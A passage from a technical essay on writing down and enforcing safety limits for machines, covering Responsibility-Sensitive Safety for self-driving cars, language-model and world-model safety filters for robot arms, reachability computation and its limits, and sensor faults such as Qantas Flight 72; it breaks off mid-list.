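Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 version of Auto GCAS as still being expanded and upgraded. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and NOWnews reports that nobody had previously adapted Auto GCAS to such aircraft. Taiwan signed a contract for the work in 2020. In October 2026, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* that new flight-control software had arrived in July and was being tested. The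 rule about the ground was the same as for every other F-16, but engineers needed years to enforce it on a different flight-control system.

Auto GCAS supports the premise that people can write down what must never happen, at least for this harm. Its requirements are tiny compared with a specification of how to fly a fighter. They leave out how to intercept another aircraft or choose a target, and pilots can invent new tactics without anyone rewriting the requirements. But the designers had to specify more than "never hit the ground". They also had to decide which flights to leave unprotected, how much risk a pilot may choose, and when a rescue becomes a nuisance, which they had to put pilots into dives to determine.

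## Harms that are hard to write as a region

The designers of Auto GCAS could rely on maps of the ground, but the designers of a self-driving car can't look up what the drivers around it will do next. They have to decide how badly other people might drive before they can say which states are safe.

### The distance to the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car on a motorway with other cars on every side. If the other drivers may do anything their cars physically can, the car in the middle cannot rule out a collision, whatever it does. The viability kernel would then contain no state in which the car is in ordinary traffic, so a car required to stay inside the kernel could never enter traffic.

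Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore settled for a weaker promise. Under their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car may still be in a crash, but it will never cause one. The model interprets the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

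1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at a rate of at most B. The rear car takes time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a during that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers before it reacts. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the third term is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which gives the rear car extra room. If the result is negative,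 the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The rear car covers 21 metres before reacting and reaches 22 metres per second. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The table shows how the safe distance changes with the two assumptions about braking.

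| Rear car brakes at least this hard | Front car brakes at most this hard | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 81.5 m |

These differences affect everyone on the road. If all cars were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required distance, one lane would carry about 1,740 cars an hour with gaps of 36.3 metres, but only about 1,170 with gaps of 56.5 metres.

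The proof that the rule works resembles the argument for Simplex. When the distance stops being safe, the rear car has to begin the prescribed response, and the formula ensures it has enough room to do so. A car with several others ahead can calculate an acceleration limit for each and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small change would spoil this. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once, like the F-16 between a ridge and another aircraft.

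### Who decides what is reasonable

The braking limit B is an assumption about how hard the driver in front will brake, and that driver's car may be able to brake harder. If the gap is 56.5 metres, based on a limit of 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 6 metres per second. The rear car's designers cannot know how good the other car's brakes are. If they assumed the worst, they would have to treat every moving car ahead as if it could stop instantly, and traffic would not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set values such as B.

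In 2022, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. For a set of common traffic situations, it lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to include, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set their values.

Parts of the model are judgements about fairness. When two cars approach each other in one lane, RSS requires the one travelling in the wrong direction to brake harder, and its inventors justify this only by saying that it makes sense. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving fundamentally social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. It also objects that nobody could derive the rules' consequences because they were not written in a formal logic, and it supplies a version in a logic of obligations and permissions.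 *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses the physics, using a theorem prover to show that cars following the distance rules do not collide. Neither paper could establish that 8 m/s² is the right value for B.

A more basic objection is that passengers want to avoid injury, whoever is to blame. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends the RSS approach by arguing that no car can avoid every situation in which others might hit it. The fifth rule also helps, since it requires a car to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault. But if drivers in some city regularly braked harder than the model assumed, a car that followed RSS perfectly could crash repeatedly without being to blame. The assumptions therefore have to reflect, at least roughly, how people really drive. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction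 to the model's logical foundations, cites a study that calibrated the model with recordings of everyday driving.

### Water over a laptop

A robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but should not carry a cup of water over one. The arm's positions and speeds could be identical in both cases, so a constraint set defined only by them cannot separate the two. The designers also need to include in the constraint set what the objects are.

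Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that gets this information from a language model. The robot first combines 50 to 200 camera images into a three-dimensional map of labelled objects. The software then prompts the language model with what the robot is holding and queries it about each nearby object in turn. These queries cover which of twelve positions relative to the object, such as "above" and "around", would be unsafe, and whether the robot should be more cautious near it. Another query covers whether the robot may tilt what it is holding. The software repeats the queries several times and takes the majority answer.

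The software then converts the answers into geometry. If "above the laptop" is unsafe, it extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around the column. A barrier-function filter like those described earlier checks commands 45 times a second to keep the gripper outside that surface. If the answer is "caution", the software changes the filter's function α so that the gripper may approach the surface only a quarter as fast.

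People steered the robot by remote control in three scenes, with five runs for each combination of scene and held object. The table gives the average share of time the robot violated at least one constraint, for three of the eight combinations.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Filter for collisions only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
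| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The zeros show that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but not that the language model listed the right ones, since a harm missing from its list would not count as a violation. Brunke and colleagues tested the lists separately against more than 50 constraints they had written. When they asked the model for all the constraints at once, it found 78 percent of theirs, and only 29 percent of its answers were on their list. When they asked one question at a time, it found 99 percent, and 60 percent of its answers were on their list.

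A recall of 99 percent is impressive, but the researchers adjusted the prompt until they were satisfied with its accuracy, so the model might do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen. Two in five of the model's constraints were unnecessary by the researchers' own standard, and each of those stops the robot from doing something harmless. The test also could not reveal a danger that the researchers had not thought of and the model's constraints did not cover.

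The forbidden column above the laptop is also only a stand-in for the real harm, which is water in the keyboard. A cup that tips over beside the laptop can ruin it without entering the column. The filter penalises tilting the cup rather than strictly forbidding it, because a strict rule could leave the optimisation without a solution. The gripper's typical rotation speed was about 75 percent lower with a cup of water than with a sponge, but nothing guarantees that the cup stays upright.

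### Spills that people recognise but cannot define

If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the sweets fall out. The spill is easy to see in a photograph, but a formula for it would need the position of every sweet and a model of how the bag bends. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the formula with labelled examples in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

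The method uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, z, and predicts how z changes with each command. People label which images show a failure. A second network, ℓ, learns from these labels to give a negative number for latent states that show a failure and a positive number for the others. The constraint set is every z with ℓ(z) ≥ 0.

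From this set, a computer approximates the states in which the robot can still prevent a spill. It looks for a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next latent state and the maximum is over the available commands. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter from z onwards if it always chooses the best command. A negative V means that failure has already happened or has become unavoidable, so the states with V(z) ≥ 0 are the viability kernel, as far as the world model can predict. In one simulation, a robot had to pick up a block from between two others without toppling them. During a clumsy attempt, ℓ detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

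For the sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 sequences of a real robot arm handling a bag of Skittles, including 150 in which an operator deliberately spilled some. They then trained a controller on demonstrations with a bag that someone had secretly sealed, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. This controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in 3 of those 4 it spilled only one. A well-trained controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not impede it.

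This is a large improvement, but far from the guarantee that a formula and a proof provide. The filter still worked when the bag was a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognised the new bags as similar to the old one but could not predict how they would move. They say that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier trained on the labels and the approximation of V can all be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows an extreme case in which a world model, outside its training data, wrongly predicted that a robot would jump from the edge of failure to a safe place.

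The method also needs examples of the harm. Spilling Skittles 150 times does little harm, but nobody could justify dropping 150 patients to teach a hospital robot what to avoid. Simulated accidents could replace real ones if someone could simulate them accurately.

Labelling is also difficult because someone has to decide how much counts as a spill. Nakamura and colleagues counted a single Skittle as a spill. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot pour rice from a bottle and counted a spill only if more than five grains fell out. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users change the constraint while the robot is running by setting how closely a situation may resemble a failure before the filter treats it as one. This makes the rule much easier to change, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

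### When safe and unsafe states look the same

No set of latent states can represent a harm if the latent state omits the harm's cause. Kim and colleagues had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. In 20 trials, a filter with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time. A filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 17. Labels alone could not fix this, because wax at a safe temperature can look much like wax that is too hot.

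With the rice, the camera could detect a spill once it happened, but not whether the opaque bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 20 percent to more than half of the movements that went on to cause a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor did so only once.

The usual response to uncertainty is to refuse more commands. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calculated the minimum share of safe movements that a filter must refuse as a result. They sort recorded movements into cells of similar latent states and similar commands. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a dangerous movement only by refusing everything in its cell. The overlap is the share of safe movements that are in a cell with at least one dangerous movement. If 120 out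 of 1,000 safe movements are, the overlap is 12 percent, and such a filter must refuse at least 12 percent of the safe movements in order to refuse every recorded danger.

A finer filter can do better within a cell, but no filter can separate two situations with identical latent states and commands. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of training the network that produces the latent state. In a navigation task, the overlap was lowest for a separate network trained only on safety labels, and the filter built on it also refused the fewest safe actions. That fits *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which notes that a latent state can contain everything needed to predict a robot's reward and still lack something needed to choose a safe action.

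### Learning the rule from people who obey it

Engineers could also learn the rule from people who already follow it, instead of writing it themselves. In inverse constraint learning, they record experts at work and look for behaviour that would have served the experts' goals but that they avoided. For example, if a driver in a forest always goes around trees, even when this makes the route longer, a computer can infer that driving into trees is forbidden.

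But Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the method instead recovers every state from which the driver could no longer avoid a tree. Control engineers call this set the backward reachable tube, and it is the complement of the viability kernel.

The reason is that a driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state that makes hitting one unavoidable. Someone who avoids the trees and someone who avoids the whole larger set behave in exactly the same way, so no recording of safe driving can tell them apart. The learning step then compares two frequencies. Let p(s) be how often a learner with no safety rule visits the state s, and q(s) how often the expert does. The best score for telling the two apart is

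c(s) = log(p(s)/q(s))

In a state from which a crash is unavoidable, q is zero and p is not, so the score is infinite. The expert visits every other state at least occasionally, so the score there is finite.

The proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits every recoverable state, but real people do not. If warehouse staff never reverse a robot down an aisle because reversing is awkward, it will look as forbidden as crashing. Qadri and colleagues note that recordings of many different tasks cover more states, which reduces this problem.

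Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars that had to drive round a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them about. One car could reverse faster than the disturbance could push it, so it could avoid a collision from almost anywhere outside the obstacle. The set learned from its demonstrations looked much like the obstacle. The other car could barely reverse, and its learned set was visibly larger. Earlier studies had mostly used agile machines, which the team says gave the impression that the method finds the original rule.

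The difference matters when engineers move the learned set to another machine. In the wall example, the highest safe speed 8 units from the wall was 4 with full-strength brakes and 2.8 with half-strength ones. A limit learned from drivers with full-strength brakes would be dangerous for a vehicle with half-strength ones. Moving a limit the other way would make the vehicle drive more slowly than necessary.

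Engineers can repair the dangerous case by treating the learned set as a rule and deriving a new region from it for the weaker brakes, which gives the correct limit of 2.8. Qadri and colleagues' ordering of the sets implies that this method is not too cautious even when the original machine was only moderately agile, although they say otherwise, because any state that is safe for the weaker machine is also safe for the stronger one. The overcautious case is harder to repair, since engineers cannot tell from the recordings how much of the limit is due to the wall and how much to the brakes.

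Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that are in every learned forbidden set. For the wall, this would give the limit for the vehicle with the strongest brakes. Stronger brakes would bring that limit closer to the original rule, "do not hit the wall", which someone could have written directly without any demonstrations.

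### Unknown limits and disputed ones

Some details are missing from these regions because nobody has measured them yet, such as how a stiffer bag bends or how hard drivers brake on a particular road. Collecting more data would supply them, though it may be slow or expensive.

Data would not settle the rest. Suppose researchers found that one emergency stop in 10,000 is harder than 8 m/s². A regulator would still have to decide whether that is rare enough to ignore, given that a higher limit means longer gaps and fewer cars in each lane. People who drive to work and people who have lost a relative in a crash may disagree about this even if they agree on the facts. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of the five grains of rice.

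An envelope can enforce a disputed limit once someone with the authority to choose has done so. The danger is that the choice can be made without anyone noticing it. The semantic filter takes a majority vote among repeated answers from a single language model, which always produces a constraint or permits the movement, whether or not the people in the house would agree.

### Harms that no single run reveals

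Other harms do not fit into a region of the machine's states even when everyone knows the facts and agrees on the rule. Suppose a hospital robot takes the back corridor when it carries controlled drugs and the main corridor when it carries anything else. Both routes are permitted, so each trip is acceptable on its own. But a thief who has watched several trips can tell from the route when the robot is carrying drugs.

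Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave such requirements a name in their 2008 paper *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property P is a set of permitted runs. If T is the set of all runs that a system can produce, the system has the property when

T ⊆ P

so it is enough to examine each run separately. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted sets of runs, and the system has it when

T ∈ H

which depends on the whole collection. The hospital needs a hyperproperty called noninterference, which in this case requires that two trips that differ only in their cargo look the same from outside. A list of forbidden positions cannot express this, because each route is harmless unless the robot uses the other one for different cargo.

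The designers can still impose a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. If the robot must always use the main corridor, no one can learn anything from its route. The rule also prevents some useful behaviour, since the back corridor may be quicker or more secure.

Two trips are enough to expose this kind of leak, so the monitor could also check, at each step, what the learned component would do with each kind of cargo, and switch to the fallback whenever the actions differed. This compares two possible trips, although only one takes place. It works only if the fallback also ignores the cargo and the cargo has no other visible effect. A heavy load that slows the robot down would still reveal the cargo.

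Unfair treatment can be written as a region if the designers add a memory of past deliveries to the state. A monitor that watches one delivery cannot tell whether the robot serves one ward faster than another. But if the designers treat a year of service as a single run, the state can include each ward's average waiting time. The rule could be, for example, that after the first hundred deliveries no two averages differ by more than five minutes. The fallback would be to serve the ward with the longer average wait next.

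That does not help with a patient who asks whether she would have waited less if she had belonged to a different ethnic group. Her question is about a run that never happened. If software made the decision, engineers could rerun it with her group changed, but they would first have to decide what else about her would have been different, such as her name, address or medical history.

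## Computing the safe region

Once an engineer has written down what must never happen as a constraint set, a monitor needs a safe region inside that set. For many machines, finding this region is the hardest part. The region for the vehicle and the wall can be written in one line because the vehicle has only two state variables and its best move is obvious. A robot arm that reaches past a person has many more variables, and its best move is seldom obvious.

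### Filling in a grid

The standard method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, described in the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The method computes the function V, which Nakamura and colleagues approximated with a neural network in their filter for the bag of sweets. V(x) is the smallest margin by which the machine will obey the rules from state x onwards if it always makes the best move. The present margin is ℓ(x), which for the vehicle is its distance from the wall.

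At 8 units from the wall and speed 3, full braking stops the vehicle 3.5 units short of the wall, so V is 3.5. At speed 5 from the same distance, the vehicle needs 12.5 units to stop, so V is −4.5, calculated as if the vehicle could continue through the wall. The states with V ≥ 0 form the viability kernel.

The traditional way to find V is to lay a grid over the possible states and store a value at every point:

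1. Set V equal to ℓ everywhere, which would be correct if the machine only had to be safe at this instant.
2. At each grid point, predict where each available command would take the machine one short step later, and look up V there. If the new state falls between grid points, interpolate.
3. Pick the command with the highest result, and replace the stored value with that result or ℓ, whichever is lower.
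4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

With a disturbance d, such as wind, the update is

V_new(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V_old(F(x, u, d))}

Each pass extends the calculation one time step further ahead. For the vehicle at 8 units and speed 5, V starts at 8. It falls to 3.5 once the passes cover one unit of time, to 0 after two units and to −4.5 after five, and then stays there. As the time steps shrink, the update becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

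The formula treats the disturbance as an opponent who sees each command before responding. A region that is safe against this opponent is also safe in any possible wind, since real wind doesn't choose its response to each command. The opponent can also represent other people. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft must stay five miles apart, and the second aircraft is the opponent.

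The calculation also produces a fallback, since the best command at each point is the one that keeps the machine in the region. The calculation works for nonlinear machines and finds regions of any shape. The values are approximate, so engineers need a small margin at the boundary.

### A trillion cells

The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points for each state variable, n variables need 100ⁿ cells.

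| State variables | Example | Cells | Memory at 8 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Vehicle and wall | 10,000 | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | Position and heading of a slow robot | 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | Position and velocity of a satellite | 1 trillion | 8 terabytes |
| 14 | Arm with seven joints | 10²⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁶ terabytes |

The arm needs 14 variables because each joint usually contributes a position and a velocity (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). The amount of computation also grows with the number of possible commands. If each of the arm's seven motors has ten settings, a simple search has to try ten million commands in every cell.

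Faster computers help little, because each additional variable multiplies the computation by a hundred. A coarser grid, with ten points per variable, would reduce the satellite problem to a million cells. But ten points along a 10-metre aisle are more than a metre apart, too coarse for deciding how close a robot may come to a person.

Chen and Tomlin (2015) considered problems with about five variables already intractable. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, they found a faster but still exact method for systems that split into parts with no influence on one another. Suppose a crane moves along two perpendicular rails, each with its own motor, and must stay inside a rectangular room. The engineers can solve each rail as its own two-variable problem, using two grids of 10,000 cells instead of one grid of 100 million. This simple split would not work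 if the room had a pillar in the middle, because the safe positions along one rail would then depend on the position along the other.

### Machines that switch between modes

Hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches between modes, pose a more fundamental obstacle than the amount of computation required. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) gives the example of a jumping robot, which pushes against the ground, flies and lands. A machine under a Simplex architecture is also a hybrid system because it switches between two controllers.

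A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in finite time for every case. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) asked when a computer can always determine whether a hybrid system will ever reach a given state. They studied systems in which each variable changes at a rate within a fixed range that depends on the mode. In their example, the water level in a tank falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve.

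The problem is decidable under two restrictions. The system must never compare two variables that have different ranges of rates, and it must assign a variable a new value whenever that variable's range of rates changes. Relaxing either restriction makes the problem undecidable. The problem is decidable for a system made entirely of clocks, but adding one stopwatch, a clock that the system can pause, makes it undecidable in general.

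The proof uses programs that can only raise, lower and test two counters, but can carry out any computation. Henzinger and colleagues show how to build a hybrid system that simulates such a program and reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts, so none can solve the reachability problem either. Finding a viability kernel with disturbances is at least as hard, because reachability is the special case in which the controller has no choices.

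The restrictions exclude a lot of ordinary physics. Turning a valve does not make the water in a tank jump to a new level, so the tank breaks the second one. Other escapes are also narrow:

- *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013) describes earlier results on systems whose variables change at constant rates within each mode. An algorithm exists for two variables, but the problem is undecidable for three or more.
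- *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that a time limit makes the problem decidable for systems like the tank without the restart rule, but only if no variable ever falls. A tank that both fills and drains doesn't qualify.

Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, showed that undecidability remains even without the unrealistic assumption of infinite precision. Some researchers had hoped otherwise because the earlier proofs relied on single trajectories that the slightest disturbance would ruin. Henzinger and Raskin rebuilt the proofs with bundles of similar trajectories. However, they note that rounding to a fixed precision does restore decidability in many cases. Within a bounded space, rounding leaves finitely many states, so a computer can examine them all, as it did for the robot in the corridor. But the result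 then describes the rounded machine, and the number of states again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Settling for a smaller region

These results rule out a general method for computing exact regions, but it may still be possible to compute a useful region for a particular machine. A single tank is easy to analyse by hand. Borquez and colleagues computed sets for hybrid systems over limited periods and tested their approach on a real four-legged robot.

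A monitor needs a safe region that contains the states in which the machine works, but it doesn't need the largest one. Although filling in 10²⁸ cells for the seven-jointed arm is infeasible, engineers can still give the arm a useful region, because an arm at rest in a clear space is safe and simulating its braking from its present state takes little computing. In other cases more computing power would not help, because the exact kernel is known but too restrictive to be useful, like the one that kept Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' car out of traffic.

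One way to find a smaller region is to fix its shape in advance. An ellipsoid in 14 variables takes only 105 numbers to describe, once its centre is known. Bansal and colleagues list methods that use ellipsoids or polytopes (shapes with flat faces) for machines with affine dynamics, and other methods for polynomial dynamics. According to Hobbs and colleagues, sum-of-squares optimisation can find regions for polynomial dynamics automatically, but it takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

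The earlier ellipse for the vehicle in a square shows how this works. Under its controller, the quantity V that defines the ellipse changes at the rate

−(0.2x₁² + 2x₂²)

The expression in brackets is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and V can't rise. This proves that the ellipse is invariant without checking every state in it. The optimisation searches for a V whose rate of change has this form.

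An ellipsoid inside the true kernel excludes some safe states, and the excluded share can grow quickly with the number of variables. If the kernel were a cube, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill 79 percent of it in two dimensions, 8 percent in six and 0.004 percent in fourteen. But volume is a crude measure of usefulness. A machine that operates mostly near the middle of the cube might never be affected by the missing corners, whereas one that works in a corner would be overruled constantly.

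Simulating the fallback at runtime avoids both the grid and the fixed shape, but errors in the model add up over the forecast. If the vehicle's brakes are 5 percent weaker than in the model, the forecast position is off by 0.025 units after one unit of time and 0.4 units after four.

### A learned value and a soft guarantee

A neural network can store V without a grid and take camera images as input. But the network may be wrong anywhere, particularly in situations that were rare in its training data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduces a filter, ACoFi, that corrects for these errors while the machine runs.

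An ordinary learned filter passes a command if its predicted safety value is above a fixed threshold. ACoFi adds a margin to the threshold. After each step it has a new image, from which it computes what the last prediction should have been, and it records any overestimate. It then sets the margin to cover most of the overestimates so far. The share it leaves uncovered, a, also changes after each step:

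a_new = a + λ(α − err)

Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate, λ controls the speed of adjustment, and err is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers a by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out at one error in every five steps, so the long-run error rate is 20 percent, even if conditions differ from those in training.

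Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits only an average, so the errors could all occur at the same dangerous corner. The filter measures errors against the network's own later values rather than against crashes. If the network overrates a hopeless state and then overrates the next one just as much, the filter may record no error. The method also does not certify the fallback, which is whatever the network rates as safest.

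In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, an unfiltered car spent an average of 15 steps in states that the network rated below the safety threshold. A fixed-threshold filter reduced this average to 1.2 steps, and ACoFi reduced it to zero. When the researchers randomly disturbed the car's speed and steering, the averages were 17.8 steps without a filter, 3.4 with the fixed-threshold filter and 2.4 with ACoFi. Every car reached its goal five times.

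A second simulation had more complicated dynamics, with fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps rated unsafe by the network | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi with α = 0.2 scored much better than the fixed threshold on the network's ratings and reached as many goals. But with either filter, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did unfiltered. Most of the lost goals may have required real danger, or the network may have rated many harmless states as unsafe. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, and there was no exact kernel to compare them with.

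### Checking a certificate in flight

Engineers can get a firmer guarantee by using a network to generate a candidate region and separate software to prove that the region is safe. The network, called a neural certificate, computes a function B that plays the same role as h in a barrier-function filter. If B satisfies the barrier conditions everywhere, the region where B ≥ 0 is invariant, however the network was trained. If the software finds a state that violates the conditions, the engineers can add it to the training data, retrain the network and check again.

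Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested certificates for a satellite that approaches another while staying within a designated line-of-sight region. The problem has six state variables, so a grid would need about a trillion cells. An existing verification tool proved a certificate with two layers of eight units in 50 seconds, and one with four layers of eight in 253 seconds. It had produced no result after two hours for one with eight layers of 16 units.

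Larger networks take longer to verify because they can have more pieces to check. Each unit in these networks is either on or off, and the network is linear across any piece of the state space where the same units are on. The tool checks the pieces along the region's boundary. The smallest network has at most 65,536 on-off patterns, and one with 128 units could have more than 10³⁸, although most of these never occur. Disproving a certificate can be much quicker, since a single piece that fails the check is enough. The tool rejected a network with 16 layers of 16 units in six seconds.

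Henzinger and colleagues therefore check only the part of the certificate that the satellite might soon need. Every 0.1 seconds, their monitor uses the limits on thrust to compute a cone containing every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor checks the pieces of the boundary that lie inside the cone. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe. The check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when the cone covered the next 20 seconds.

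The monitor was run from 323 random starting states. It found a violation of the certificate that the tool had rejected in 5 runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. In the other 142 runs, the satellite never came near enough to a flaw for the monitor to find one. A faulty certificate can therefore be good enough for part of the state space, which a check of the whole space would not reveal.

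However, a proof completed before launch lets engineers find out whether the certificate is sound while they can still replace it. A warning in flight helps only if the satellite has a fail-safe and time to use it. Henzinger and colleagues caution that there may not be enough time if the satellite is close to the boundary, where the monitor also has the most pieces to check. Like Black-Box Simplex, which checks plans during operation, their monitor needs a model to predict where the machine could go.

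### When the machine stops matching its model

A proof covers only the disturbances that the engineers allowed for, as the wet floor and the gust in the wall example showed, and choosing that allowance is part of the specification. If a disturbance can accelerate the vehicle towards the wall by up to D, and the brakes have strength 1, the highest safe speed 8 units from the wall is √(16(1 − D)).

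| Largest push allowed for, D | Highest safe speed at 8 units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| More than 1 | None: the region is empty |

If D is more than 1, a persistent push could drive the vehicle into the wall from any distance, so no safe region exists. An engineer who tries to allow for every possible disturbance can therefore end up without one, even though the vehicle would work safely on almost any real floor.

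Measurements help engineers choose a bound on the disturbance, but don't determine it. Suppose engineers record 1,000 stops and the disturbance never exceeds 0.25. If future stops are like the recorded ones, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the disturbance will exceed 0.25 in fewer than about 3 stops per 1,000. For a robot that makes 1,000 stops a day, that could still mean an average of almost three a day. Someone has to decide whether to accept that risk, slow the robot down or pay for more tests.

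The machine also changes after it is measured. Brakes wear, tyres lose grip and loads get heavier, while the stored region stays the same. A monitor can check for this drift by comparing each predicted state with the state measured next. If the difference is larger than the allowance, either the model no longer fits the machine or the sensors are wrong.

That comparison can reveal a fault only in something the machine is using. A vehicle whose learned component drives smoothly may not brake hard for weeks, so the first sign of worn brakes could come when the fallback has to make an emergency stop. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the vehicle make a hard stop every morning, well away from any wall, and recomputing the safe region if the stop takes too long.

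## Telling whether the system is inside the region

The monitor in the wall example can get the vehicle's distance and speed only from sensors. Suppose a faulty sensor reports 8 units to the wall when the true distance is 4. The monitor allows a speed of 4, the correct limit for 8 units, and the vehicle hits the wall at a speed of 2.8 even though the fallback brakes at full strength. The region and the fallback were both sound, but the third premise of the argument for envelopes, that the system can tell while it runs whether it is inside the region, was false.

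Engineers can allow for small errors by designing the monitor for the worst case. If the reported distance is accurate to within 0.5 units, a reported distance of 8 could mean a true distance of only 7.5, for which the highest safe speed is about 3.87. If the reported speed is accurate to within 0.2, the true speed could be that much higher than reported, so the monitor allows a reported speed of up to 3.67. This works as long as the errors stay within their bounds, but in two well-documented aviation cases they exceeded them.

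### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It pitched down again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

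The flight computers had acted to prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. If this angle passes a limit, the A330's computers lower the nose, whatever the pilots are doing with their sidesticks. The true angle was only about 2 degrees, but one of the three units that supplied the measurement had begun to send brief false values.

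The computers had a procedure for handling false values:

1. Normally, they use the average of the angles from units 1 and 2.
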